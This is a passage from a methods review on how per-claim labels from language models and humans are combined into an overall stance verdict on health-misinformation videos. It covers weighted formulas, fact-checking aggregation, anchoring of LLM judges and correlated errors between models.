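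The two results are more compatible than they seem. Yang and colleagues also asked a model to assign numerical weights directly, which changed accuracy by between −1.2% and +1.1% compared with equal weights. The plain method in Qian and colleagues already uses weights of roughly this kind, so their experiment compares a more elaborate scheme with simple weights, rather than weights with no weights. On this evidence, weights that a model assigns directly help very little, rearranging them doesn't reliably help, and careful comparisons can add a few points. The studies still disagree about a scheme that reduces the weight of criteria whose results tend to coincide. It helped on all six benchmarks in the second study and did almost nothing in the first, perhaps because of the different starting points.

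Both studies concern the quality of answers and not the stance of documents, but the arithmetic is closer than one might expect. When a weighted sum compares two answers, the difference between their scores is

$$\sum_k w_k t_k,$$

where $t_k$ is +1 if only the first answer meets criterion $k$, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as a weighted sum of claim labels. The weights matter only when each answer wins on some criteria, just as they matter only in conflict cases.

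The weights represent something quite different, however. Yang and colleagues derive theirs from the question and the criteria alone and use the same weights for every answer, so their method doesn't account for how many minutes a particular video spends on a myth. Pairwise comparisons also don't measure how *much* more one criterion matters. If a model judged the detoxification myth worse than each of the others and saw no difference among the rest, that myth's weight would be exactly $\alpha$ times each of the others. The researcher picks $\alpha$, and it would have to exceed 15 to change the verdict on the 12-minute video. On Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, accuracy hardly depended on $\alpha$ once it reached 2, but the verdict on a single borderline video can depend on it completely. They also warn that in fields such as healthcare the model may not know enough to judge which criteria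 matter most.

### Combining verdicts in fact-checking

Fact-checking systems have to combine verdicts too, usually about whether evidence supports a claim. In Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar's *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a program picks the five sentences of a scientific text that are most relevant to a claim. A small language model then reads each sentence separately and estimates the probability that it supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The main formula weights these probabilities by each sentence's relevance $R_i$:

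$$S_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} R_i\, p_i^{\text{sup}}, \qquad S_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} R_i\, p_i^{\text{con}}.$$

The verdict is "support" if $S_{\text{sup}}$ makes up at least 52% of the two sums together, "contradict" if $S_{\text{con}}$ does, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. This rule reached a macro F1 of 0.724 on 166 development claims. A rule that compared only the strongest supporting signal with the strongest contradicting one got 0.645, and a rule that used only the most relevant sentence got 0.571. Adding up all the evidence worked better than using only the strongest signals or the most relevant sentence, which is slight evidence against "any support decides".

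On the main benchmark of 2,035 claims, the formula's macro F1 then fell to 0.316, while Qwen3 8B, a fairly small language model that read the same five sentences together, scored 0.794. The development claims all had evidence for or against them, but half of the benchmark claims didn't. Because the formula leaves out the neutral probabilities, it can reach a verdict even when almost all the probability is neutral. For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the remaining 3% leaned just far enough towards support to produce a verdict of support.

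The weighted sum for the 12-minute video has the same flaw, because it leaves out neutral minutes. A two-hour podcast that is neutral except for one careless half-minute in favour of detoxification would score +1, the same as a two-hour lecture in favour of it. Such a formula probably needs a second condition, such as a minimum share of the running time.

The formula's poor overall result is weaker evidence about conflict cases than it first appears. On the part of the benchmark where every claim had evidence for or against it, the formula's accuracy was 0.743, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 for the three language models in the study. The models' overall advantage came almost entirely from recognising when evidence was missing, and a conflict case always has evidence on both sides. The formula also used the output of a weaker model that was given one sentence at a time, so the comparison doesn't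 isolate the difference between a formula and a model's judgement.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried accepting a verdict only if the formula and the language model agreed, and otherwise answering "not enough evidence". This lowered Qwen3's macro F1 from 0.794 to 0.739, because it overturned 133 correct verdicts and fixed only 11 wrong ones. When the two agreed, however, they were right 91% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign that a verdict might be wrong, but it didn't justify changing the verdict to neutral. For the same reason, it is better to treat "uncertain" as a reason to look again than as equivalent to "neither".

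*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* uses a debate between models only when its agreement score falls in an uncertain band. The system retrieves ten articles, discards any that are off topic, and weights the rest from 0 to 6 by how many features of a scientific report they contain, such as a statement of limitations. The score is the weighted average of the articles' verdicts, each +1 or −1. If it is at least 0.7 in either direction, the system bases its verdict on the score alone.

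| Dataset | Share settled by the formula | F1 on those claims | F1 overall, formula only | F1 overall, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 64.9% | 92.0 | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| TREC-Health | 50.1% | 88.6 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| HealthFC | 58.1% | 84.0 | 74.3 | 82.4 |

The formula was reliable when the articles agreed. The debate improved the remaining verdicts on two of the datasets but made them worse on SciFact, so giving the hard cases to a model doesn't always help. The drop on SciFact reflects only a handful of verdicts, though, because only about 66 claims went to debate there.

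An older approach estimates the weights from the data. In *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) had a Llama 2 model answer 19 questions about a news article, such as whether it cites experts or has a sensational tone. They object to a majority vote because it treats accurate and inaccurate signals alike and because it counts closely related signals twice, as happens with the three overlapping myths. Their statistical model estimates each signal's reliability from how the signals agree across many articles, without human labels. The average macro F1 over four datasets was 0.78, compared with 0.57 when the same Llama model was asked directly whether the article contained misinformation.

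That large gap favours a formula over a holistic judgement, but Llama 2 is very old, and a current model would probably do much better at the direct question. The method also treats the 19 answers as noisy measurements of one hidden fact, so a signal that often disagrees with the others looks unreliable. This assumption suits credibility better than stance, because the claim labels in a conflict case may all be correct if the video opposes one myth and promotes another.

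### Formulas against human experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with holistic judgement for more than seventy years, using human experts as the judges instead of language models. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted things such as academic success or whether a parolee would reoffend. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) found a similar result across 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%.

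The formulas can outperform human judges without good weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes describes judges who predicted the grades of psychology graduate students from ten variables. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Putting the same variables on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

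The work here could be divided in a similar way. Language models label single myths fairly well, and a formula could combine those labels into an overall stance without the inconsistency that hurts human experts. A judge may also not gain much from having the full transcript. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they also had material from an interview, even though it should have helped them.

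There are also good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to a video's overall stance. In most of these studies, predictions could be checked against a later outcome, such as a grade or a relapse, and the formula could predict it better than the experts. A video's stance has no such outcome. It is usually checked against a label that people chose by holistic judgement, so a formula can win only by matching those labels better than a language model does. That is harder for the formula, and success would show that it imitates human judgement well, not that it is more accurate than people.

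A weighted sum also assumes that each piece of information means much the same thing regardless of the others. High test scores, for example, are a good sign in almost any application. But the meaning of the nine minutes defending medication depends on how one interprets the end of the video, and fixed weights on the separate labels cannot express that dependence.

Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule a formula: the formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the person knows that the professor has just broken a leg. A video can contain a similarly decisive detail. If the speaker spent nine minutes defending methadone and then added, "That's what the clinics want you to believe", that sentence would reverse everything before it. A judge with the whole transcript should catch this, but a program that labelled each segment separately would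 miss it. The labelling models in MythTriage also read the video's text as a whole, one myth at a time, so they might catch it earlier. Meehl worried that people see such exceptions everywhere and overrule the formula far too often. Whether language models do the same with conflict cases is an open question.

### True statements that mislead together

The best argument for reading the whole text is that a document can mislead without making a false statement. For example, a video might say that methadone is an opioid, that patients become physically dependent on it, that many take it for years and that stopping suddenly causes withdrawal. All of this is true. But if the video leaves out that methadone greatly reduces the risk of dying, most viewers will conclude that the treatment merely replaces one drug with another, which is the first myth on the list. A strict labeller would find no statement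 of the myth and answer "neither" for all eight claims. Each "neither" counts as zero, so the overall score would be zero however the claims were weighted.

Content of this general kind can have a large impact. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines. It defined a link's impact as its effect on a viewer's intention to get vaccinated, multiplied by the number of people who saw it. The most influential vaccine-sceptical link was a *Chicago Tribune* story reporting that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. According to MIT Sloan (2024), where two of the researchers worked, the story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the links that fact-checkers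 had flagged as misinformation.

Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that the unflagged links that encouraged scepticism had 46 times the overall impact of the flagged ones. Most of that difference comes from audience size, since flagged links made up 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Each view of a flagged link did more harm than a view of an unflagged one. The study therefore shows that true but misleading stories change intentions, but not that they persuade people better than lies do. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of a story's negative effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines are a danger to health, which is a property of its message as a whole.

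This study's findings may not carry over to overall stance, because Allen and colleagues measured how a story affected its audience. A newspaper that reports a death may have no position on vaccines, so a judge that labelled the *Tribune* story "opposes vaccination" would be right about its effect but arguably wrong about its stance. If the labelling instructions let labellers count what a document clearly implies, some of these cases become ordinary "supports" labels, which a formula can handle.

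A model that sees the whole text can also miss how its parts mislead together. Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan (2025), in *FACT5*, built a system that splits a political statement into single claims and checks each one. A language model then judges the whole statement, using the claims, their verdicts and the original wording. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the most common error over 150 statements was rating a half-true statement as mostly true (14 times). Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the model gave credit for the true parts and didn't penalise the faulty inference linking them. They base this on a small number of cases, which another model sorted into types of fallacy, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old and small model. Still, this is roughly the mistake one would expect from a formula that averages the claim verdicts, even though the model had the full statement.

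The methadone video made of true statements has no conflicting claim labels, so a procedure like the one in MythTriage would never send it to the judge. To find such videos, researchers would have to also send the judge a sample of the "neither" documents, or tell the people and models labelling single claims to count what a video implies.

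## How errors in the claim labels reach the verdict

Wrong claim labels can also keep a video from the judge, and they can affect the verdict in two other ways.

### False conflicts, hidden conflicts and misled judges

A wrong label can create a conflict that isn't there. Suppose a video supports two of the eight opioid myths and takes no position on the other six. The fixed rule in MythTriage correctly gives it the verdict "supports". If the labeller (the person or model that assigns the claim labels) wrongly marks one of the six as opposed, the video goes to the judge instead. Each extra claim adds another chance of a wrong label. If each of the six claims has a 1% chance of being wrongly marked as opposed, about 6% of such videos become false conflicts. If one-sided videos also outnumber real conflicts by ten to one, the judge receives about six false conflicts for every ten real ones.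 The damage is limited because the judge can still read the transcript and answer "supports".

The labeller can hide a real conflict by missing every label on one side. The 12-minute video, which supports three myths and opposes two, is fairly safe because the labeller would have to miss at least two labels. A video that opposes four myths and recommends detoxification once loses its conflict if the labeller misses that one recommendation. The fixed rule then returns "opposes", and the video never reaches the judge, whose prompt includes a harm guideline meant for such videos. The test of the judge by Jung and colleagues can't reveal these errors because all 126 test videos already had conflicting labels.

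A wrong label can also mislead a judge that sees the video. If the labeller wrongly marks the 12-minute video as opposing the detoxification myth, the labels show three myths opposed and two supported, and the video's most dangerous advice counts in its favour. The judge could detect the mistake from the transcript, but only if it does not assume the label is correct.

### How often all eight labels are right

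With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the eight myths was 0.882, 0.849, 0.869, 0.905, 0.889, 0.869, 0.889 and 0.977. If its errors on different myths were independent, the probability that a video has eight correct labels would be the product:

$$0.882 \times 0.849 \times 0.869 \times 0.905 \times 0.889 \times 0.869 \times 0.889 \times 0.977 \approx 0.40.$$

About 60% of videos would then have at least one wrong label and 40% would have none, even though the average label is 89% accurate. DeBERTa, the small model that supplied most of the labels for recommended videos, was less accurate, and the same calculation gives about 17% of videos with no wrong labels. The combined system probably falls between the two.

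The errors are probably not independent, because a model that misses a speaker's sarcasm is likely to get several myths wrong in the same video. Without assuming independence, GPT-4o's eight accuracies are compatible with anything from 13% of videos being fully correct (if no two errors fall on the same video) to 85% (if errors overlap as much as possible). If errors cluster, more than 40% of videos are fully correct, but the rest tend to have several wrong labels each.

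The test videos were also harder than most YouTube videos because Jung and colleagues chose them to be rich in relevant content. When they checked the combined system on 100 random videos from the recommendation data, its accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 on every myth. It got ten of the 800 labels wrong, so at least 90 of the videos had all eight labels correct. But most of those videos had nothing to do with opioids, and a model can easily label such videos "neither" on all eight myths. Conflict cases are relevant by definition, so the 40% figure is probably a better guide to them, and it may even be optimistic.

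Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels for the videos, because the experts did not always agree with each other. Their agreement on individual myths, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.67 to 0.81.

### Korean news articles with labels inside the text

Lee and colleagues measured how much wrong labels reduce the performance of a model that reads them. Their task is related to judging overall stance, but the labels apply to parts of an article rather than to separate claims.

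The K-News-Stance dataset has 2,000 articles from 31 Korean outlets on 47 national issues, such as a ban on eating dog meat. It includes only analysis and opinion pieces, which are more likely to take a position than plain reports. Two trained annotators gave each article an overall stance (638 supportive, 674 neutral and 688 oppositional) and labelled 21,650 headlines, opening paragraphs, closing paragraphs and direct quotations. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the type of segment. The 1,001 test articles cover different issues from the 999 training articles, so a model can't do well just by learning which side the press takes on an issue.

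The JoA-ICL method has three steps. RoBERTa, a small model trained on human-labeled segments, labels the segments of a new article. A program inserts these labels into the article as tags. A larger language model then reads the tagged article and gives its overall stance. To see how well the larger model could do with correct labels, the researchers also ran it with the annotators' segment labels, known as *oracle labels*.

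They tried four prompts for each model, with or without step-by-step reasoning and with or without six worked examples. The table shows accuracy with the plain prompt, which has neither, and with whichever prompt worked best in each column.

| Model | Plain: no labels | Plain: predicted | Plain: oracle | Best: no labels | Best: predicted | Best: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.594 | 0.571 | 0.724 | 0.597 | 0.607 | 0.796 |
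| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.758 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.778 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.568 | 0.591 | 0.791 | 0.568 | 0.639 | 0.815 |
| EXAONE 2.4B | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.837 | 0.554 | 0.601 | 0.837 |

Oracle labels greatly improved every model's accuracy, to as high as 0.837. Predicted labels helped much less, with a best accuracy of 0.678. With the plain prompt, predicted labels lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 0.594 to 0.571 and barely changed Gemini's. When each model's best prompts are compared, predicted labels improved all four models, but only by 5% to 29% as much as oracle labels did.

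Whether predicted labels help seems to depend on worked examples in the prompt. For the three commercial models, predicted labels raised accuracy in all six comparisons with examples and lowered it in four of the six without them. Perhaps the examples show a model that an article's stance can differ from the labels on its parts. Without labels, the examples lowered these models' accuracy in most cases, so part of the gain only makes up for that loss. EXAONE, which the researchers had fine-tuned, did far worse with examples of any kind. The judge in MythTriage has no worked examples, and without them predicted labels lowered the accuracy of both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

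EXAONE gained the most from correct labels, and it also had the largest gap between oracle and predicted labels, at 0.236. A model that relies heavily on its labels does very well when they are correct, but any errors in them carry over into its verdict.

The oracle figures may overstate what perfect labelling could achieve. The same two people labelled the segments and the articles, and their view of a whole article could have influenced how they read an ambiguous quotation in it. If so, the oracle labels contain information about the article's overall label that a separate labeller could not supply.

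The remaining errors also lean away from supportive verdicts. Without labels, Gemini recognised fewer than half of the 323 supportive test articles, calling 128 neutral and 48 oppositional. Adding predicted labels helped somewhat but left the same pattern, so a count of supportive articles based on these verdicts would probably be too low.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on German articles that had no segment labels. They trained RoBERTa by giving every segment the label of its whole article, though that label must often be wrong for the segment. The predicted labels still raised accuracy with the plain prompt, from 0.549 to 0.593 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.566 to 0.614 for Gemini and 0.487 to 0.590 for Claude. Such crude labels may have helped because RoBERTa had learned from hundreds of human labels how the annotators used the categories, and its predictions gave some of that information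 to models that had not been given any human labels.

### When a noisy label helps

A little algebra shows why noisy labels can go either way. Take a question with two possible answers. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy without the label and $b$ the label's accuracy. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the judge gives way in a fraction $f$ of disagreements, whichever side is right, its accuracy changes by

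$$f\,(b - a).$$

Deferring to labels at random helps only if the labels are more accurate than the judge. A judge can gain from less accurate labels only if it accepts correct labels more often than wrong ones when it disagrees with them. Suppose the judge is 80% accurate, the labels are 70% accurate and their errors are independent. If the judge accepts a random half of the labels it disagrees with, its accuracy falls by 5 points. If it accepts 60% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises by $0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 - 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.3$, or about 3.6 points.

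GPT-4o-mini and the other models in the Korean study are old, and a current model would probably read the articles better on its own. Labels from a small model like RoBERTa would then help less, and following them could make its verdicts less accurate.

### The pull of an earlier label

Whether a judge can tell good labels from bad ones depends partly on anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The models saw the text alone, the text with a note that it was a revision, or the text with that note, an attempt number and a "prior score". The prior score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

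Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw a prior score. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose average changed by only 0.01. In standard deviations, the largest drop was 0.71, for Llama 3.2 3B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The design doesn't isolate the prior score, so some of the effect comes from the revision note and the attempt number.

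The size of the prior score sometimes hardly mattered. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw a prior score, and its probabilities for each score were almost the same whether the prior was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, higher priors led to higher scores.

The prompt presented the scores as genuine, so giving them some weight is reasonable, and it would be too harsh to call all of this bias. But the judge has no way to determine how much weight the scores deserve.

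Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to judging overall stance, because its labels were categories. It used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older Llama model had labelled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1, the model that judged the conflict cases in MythTriage, then labelled the messages again, with or without being shown a wrong earlier label. The wrong label was Llama's own if Llama had mislabelled the message; otherwise, the researchers picked a wrong label at random.

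| | No earlier label | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| 222 messages Llama got wrong: GPT-4.1 correct | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| The same messages: GPT-4.1 gives Llama's wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| 219 messages Llama got right: GPT-4.1 correct | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| The same messages: GPT-4.1 gives the random wrong label | 11.4% | 18.7% |

Showing GPT-4.1 the wrong label roughly halved the number of corrections. The model also switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages in the second group that it had labelled correctly on its own.

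The researchers tried two remedies, and neither worked reliably. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason through each criterion before scoring a summary increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points, and warning it to disregard earlier scores left the drop at 0.46. The warning worked better on the second group of messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. But on the messages that Llama had got wrong, the wrong label reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning. The judge in MythTriage gets nearly the opposite instruction, which is to take the claim labels into account while also looking beyond them.

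### Labels on similar cases

Newer models also respond strongly to recorded labels. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to approve or deny refund and claim requests under written policies. The prompt included three similar past cases with their recorded decisions. The researchers changed either the decisions or the facts of those cases and kept the request the same. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

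On 65 requests under nine real policies, changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33. In a separate test on invented policies, turning on thinking reduced the effect on DeepSeek from 55 points to 38.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek approved 26 points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. The request may have looked weak next to stronger ones. The effect was about the same on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it was not simply a correction.

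These labels belong to other cases, whereas a claim label concerns the same video as the verdict but answers a narrower question. The effect of the recorded decisions depended heavily on how similar the cases were, falling from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were variants of a different request under the same policy. In another test that used such cases, the effect was close to zero on requests that DeepSeek always denied without them and about 13 points on requests where its decisions varied. Conflict cases are mostly close calls, so they are probably where labels most influence a judge of overall stance.

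### When the labeller and the judge make the same mistake

In the message experiment, GPT-4.1 gave Llama's wrong label 66% of the time before it was shown that label, so anchoring can't explain the agreement. Either the two models, which come from different companies, made the same mistake independently, or the human labels followed a convention that neither model had learned.

In MythTriage, the labeller and the judge are more closely related. DeBERTa was trained on GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company. Models from one company are likely to share training data and methods, so they may misread the same phrases. A judge that misreads the transcript in the same way as the labeller will confirm the wrong label.

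A correlation between errors shows how much this matters. If the labeller and the judge each get a claim wrong with probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then the probability that the judge is wrong when the labeller is wrong equals

$$p + \rho\,(1 - p).$$

If the labeller and the judge each err with probability $p = 0.11$, close to GPT-4o's average error, and their errors are independent, the judge would miss 11% of the labeller's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, it would miss about 47%, even without seeing the labels.

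Correlations of about this size are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on a task much like claim labelling, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes were false "contradictions". If claim labellers have the same tendency, they will add false "opposes" labels and create false conflicts.

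Using a judge from another company helps only a little. In Kohli's data, the error correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more, but accuracy was the stronger predictor of agreement, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes.

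More recent models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. A weaker model is therefore a more independent checker, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the check would raise many false alarms.

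Asking the same model twice is not a good check on its labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds strong correlation between repeated ratings of the same item in every setting it examined with seven open-weight models.

Some shared errors may come from the task itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. It lists possible causes including shared training, overly literal reading, unwritten conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them. Clearer labelling instructions would help with unwritten conventions, but changing the model probably would not.

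### What to show the judge

Hiding the labels is the simplest and best-supported remedy. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant earlier scores where possible. Yao and colleagues tested this by corrupting a quarter of the recorded decisions in a store of past cases. When DeepSeek saw the decisions, its approval rate moved 18 points in the direction of the random errors, compared with its rate when all the records were correct. Hiding the decisions reduced the difference to 3 points. When the errors fell on the cases that the search ranked highest, the difference was 40 points with the decisions visible and 17 with them hidden. Hidden labels can't pass on errors, so the 17 points presumably reflect the loss of the correct labels.

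Hiding the claim labels from a judge of overall stance would have the same drawback. Unlike a random score, the labels are relevant evidence, and the Korean study suggests that accurate ones help a lot. Hiding them also doesn't correct shared errors.

Showing the judge only the excerpts gives it some of the evidence without the labeller's conclusion. None of these studies tests this for overall stance, and the excerpts are not neutral because GPT-4o picks them to justify its labels. A passage it misread may appear without the sentence that would correct it, and a claim it missed may have no excerpt. Excerpts could also sway the verdict without labels, since the facts of past cases shifted decisions substantially in Yao and colleagues' results even when the labels were absent. If researchers use excerpts, it would be better to select every passage that mentions a claim, whatever its stance,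 and include the surrounding sentences.

Showing the labeller's confidence could help the judge decide which labels to doubt. In the algebra above, the judge would then defer to correct labels more often than to wrong ones. But this works only if confident labels are more accurate and the judge responds to the confidence score. GPT-4.1 reacted almost identically to prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 on the creative-writing text, which suggests that a judge may not always respond to such scores. Confidence may be more useful for deciding which labels to recheck. MythTriage already uses it this way to decide which cases DeBERTa passes to GPT-4o.

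Yao and colleagues rechecked labels by having a model decide each past case again without seeing the recorded decision. In an additional analysis, this removed most of the shift caused by the corrupted labels, but the checker made errors of its own. On the measure the researchers had planned in advance, which includes those errors, the estimated reductions were 31% to 50%, short of their 70% goal.

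A judge could also read the transcript first and the labels second. This needs two separate calls, because labels in the prompt can influence a model even if the instructions tell it to read the transcript first. In the first call, the judge gives a verdict from the transcript alone. In the second, it sees the labels and says whether it would change its answer, and the researchers keep both verdicts. The labels can't influence the first verdict, and if the verdict changes, a person should watch the video. Nobody seems to have tested this on overall stance, and the judge's first verdict could anchor its second. With only 256 conflict cases in MythTriage, the extra calls would cost very little, so this is probably the best of the four options for a study of that size.

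None of these remedies recovers a hidden conflict, because they apply only to videos that have already reached the judge. Researchers could send a video to the judge whenever the labeller gives, say, a 20% probability to a label on the opposite side. This would create more false conflicts, but the judge can still resolve those from the transcript. Researchers could also have people watch a random sample of the one-sided videos to estimate how many conflicts the labels miss.

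## Instructions about prominence, framing and harm

In MythTriage, Jung and colleagues told the language model judge not to simply count myths, to weigh prominence, tone and harm, and to use "neither" sparingly. No published study seems to isolate the effect of any of these instructions on overall stance. Studies of related tasks suggest that instructions do change verdicts, but the size of the change is often hard to predict from the wording, and sometimes the direction is too.

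### Counting and prominence

A judge told not to count myths must estimate how much each one matters to the video's message. For the 12-minute video about opioid medication, which supports three myths and opposes two, the instruction weakens the main argument for "supports". For a video that dismisses four myths in a sentence each and then promotes one for ten minutes, it weakens the argument for "opposes". The instruction doesn't specify what should replace the count, or whether the count still matters a little. A speaker who endorses five of the eight myths probably has a consistent view, even if each endorsement is short.

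Prominence is the usual replacement, but it could mean running time, position or emphasis. The 12-minute video spends nine minutes opposing the myths and two supporting them, so by running time it opposes them. If the title is "How to detox safely" and the speaker returns to detoxification in the last sentence, position favours "supports". Emphasis includes repetition and tone of voice, but a transcript preserves only the repetition. Two judges told to "evaluate how prominent each myth is" could choose different measures and reach opposite verdicts while both following the instruction.

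The closest evidence on position comes from the Korean news study. Lee and colleagues also removed the labels from one type of segment at a time while leaving the text in place. The table shows how accurately EXAONE 2.4B judged whole articles with oracle labels, and how accurately Gemini 2.0 Flash did so with labels predicted by RoBERTa.

| Labels removed | EXAONE, oracle labels | Gemini, predicted labels |
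|---|---|---|
| None | 0.837 | 0.678 |
| Headline | 0.827 | 0.672 |
| Opening paragraph | 0.763 | 0.610 |
| Closing paragraph | 0.767 | 0.663 |
| Quotations | 0.828 | 0.676 |

With oracle labels, the ending mattered almost as much as the opening, and the headline hardly mattered. The test measures what each label adds to the others, and the headline tends to agree with the opening, so a model that loses the headline's label can get most of the same information from the opening. Taken alone, the headline, opening and closing labels each have an association of about 0.7 with the article's label on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.3 for quotations.

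The ending mattered much less in the second column, where removing its label lowered the score by 1.5 points instead of 7. The columns differ in both the model and the quality of the labels, so it's hard to say why. Genre may matter too. In the Gemini test, removing the closing label did not change accuracy on opinion pieces, but there were only 100 of them.

The position of sentences seems to carry information beyond the amount of text labelled. Gemini's accuracy was 0.678 when Lee and colleagues labelled headlines, openings, endings and quotations, but 0.649 when they labelled randomly chosen sentences of the same total length. It is less clear whether the same positions matter on YouTube, because a video may open with a teaser and end with a request to subscribe.

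None of these tests varies an instruction about prominence. They show which labels help a model match two Korean annotators, and a judge might already give weight to the opening without being told to. The model also sometimes got an article's stance wrong when its quotations disagreed, even with correct labels on every quotation, which is perhaps more relevant to conflict cases. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the model only the most salient quotations. That would move the decision about prominence to an earlier step, where somebody would still have to define "salient".

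### Tone and framing

A judge told to weigh tone and framing has to estimate the attitude that the wording conveys. "Some patients come off methadone within a year" is a plain report, but adding "thankfully" implies that coming off methadone is the goal, which is one of the eight myths. Framing can also shift a verdict the other way, as when a speaker repeats a myth to mock it.

The instruction leaves at least two things undefined. The first is whether the tone of other people shown in a video's clips counts, which the judge has to decide. The second is the baseline for judging framing. The word "thankfully" stands out only next to the same sentence without it, and a video doesn't come with a neutral version for comparison.

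Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) solved the baseline problem in *JANUS* by constructing the facts themselves. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. A model then summarised each scenario's six facts twice, once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as enrolling families in an insurance plan. In one pair of summaries, the neutral version gave an annual maximum of \$8,900, and the institution's version gave it as "just \$8,900".

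Their measure of emphasis has the same form as the weighted sum of minutes for the 12-minute video. If $T^+$ is the number of tokens that a summary spends on favourable facts and $T^-$ the number it spends on adverse ones, then

$$\text{emphasis} = \frac{T^+ - T^-}{T^+ + T^-}.$$

Ordering is the share of pairs in which the favourable fact comes before the adverse one, with ties counting as half. For framing, a small model, Qwen3 8B, compares each sentence with the original fact and scores it +1 if the wording favours the institution's goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. The framing measure is the average of these scores minus the average for the neutral summary.

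All 12 model configurations tested shifted their framing towards the goal, by 0.20 on average, but the other measures did not always move with it. GPT-5.4's framing score rose by 0.20 while its emphasis rose by only 0.01. DeepSeek V4 without thinking gave slightly less space to favourable facts (−0.03), even though it placed them earlier and described them more favourably. Nearly all the facts stayed in the summaries. A judge that measured prominence by length alone could therefore miss most of a text's slant. Models wrote these summaries to order, so the results don't show how often YouTube speakers do this.

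The framing judge was fairly accurate. In a manual check of 100 sentences, chosen so that the judge's three scores were about equally common, the human and model scores matched on 79, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.685. In 16 of the 21 mismatches, the model scored the wording as more favourable to the goal than the person did. A judge of overall stance with the same bias would probably classify some critical remarks about a myth as neutral.

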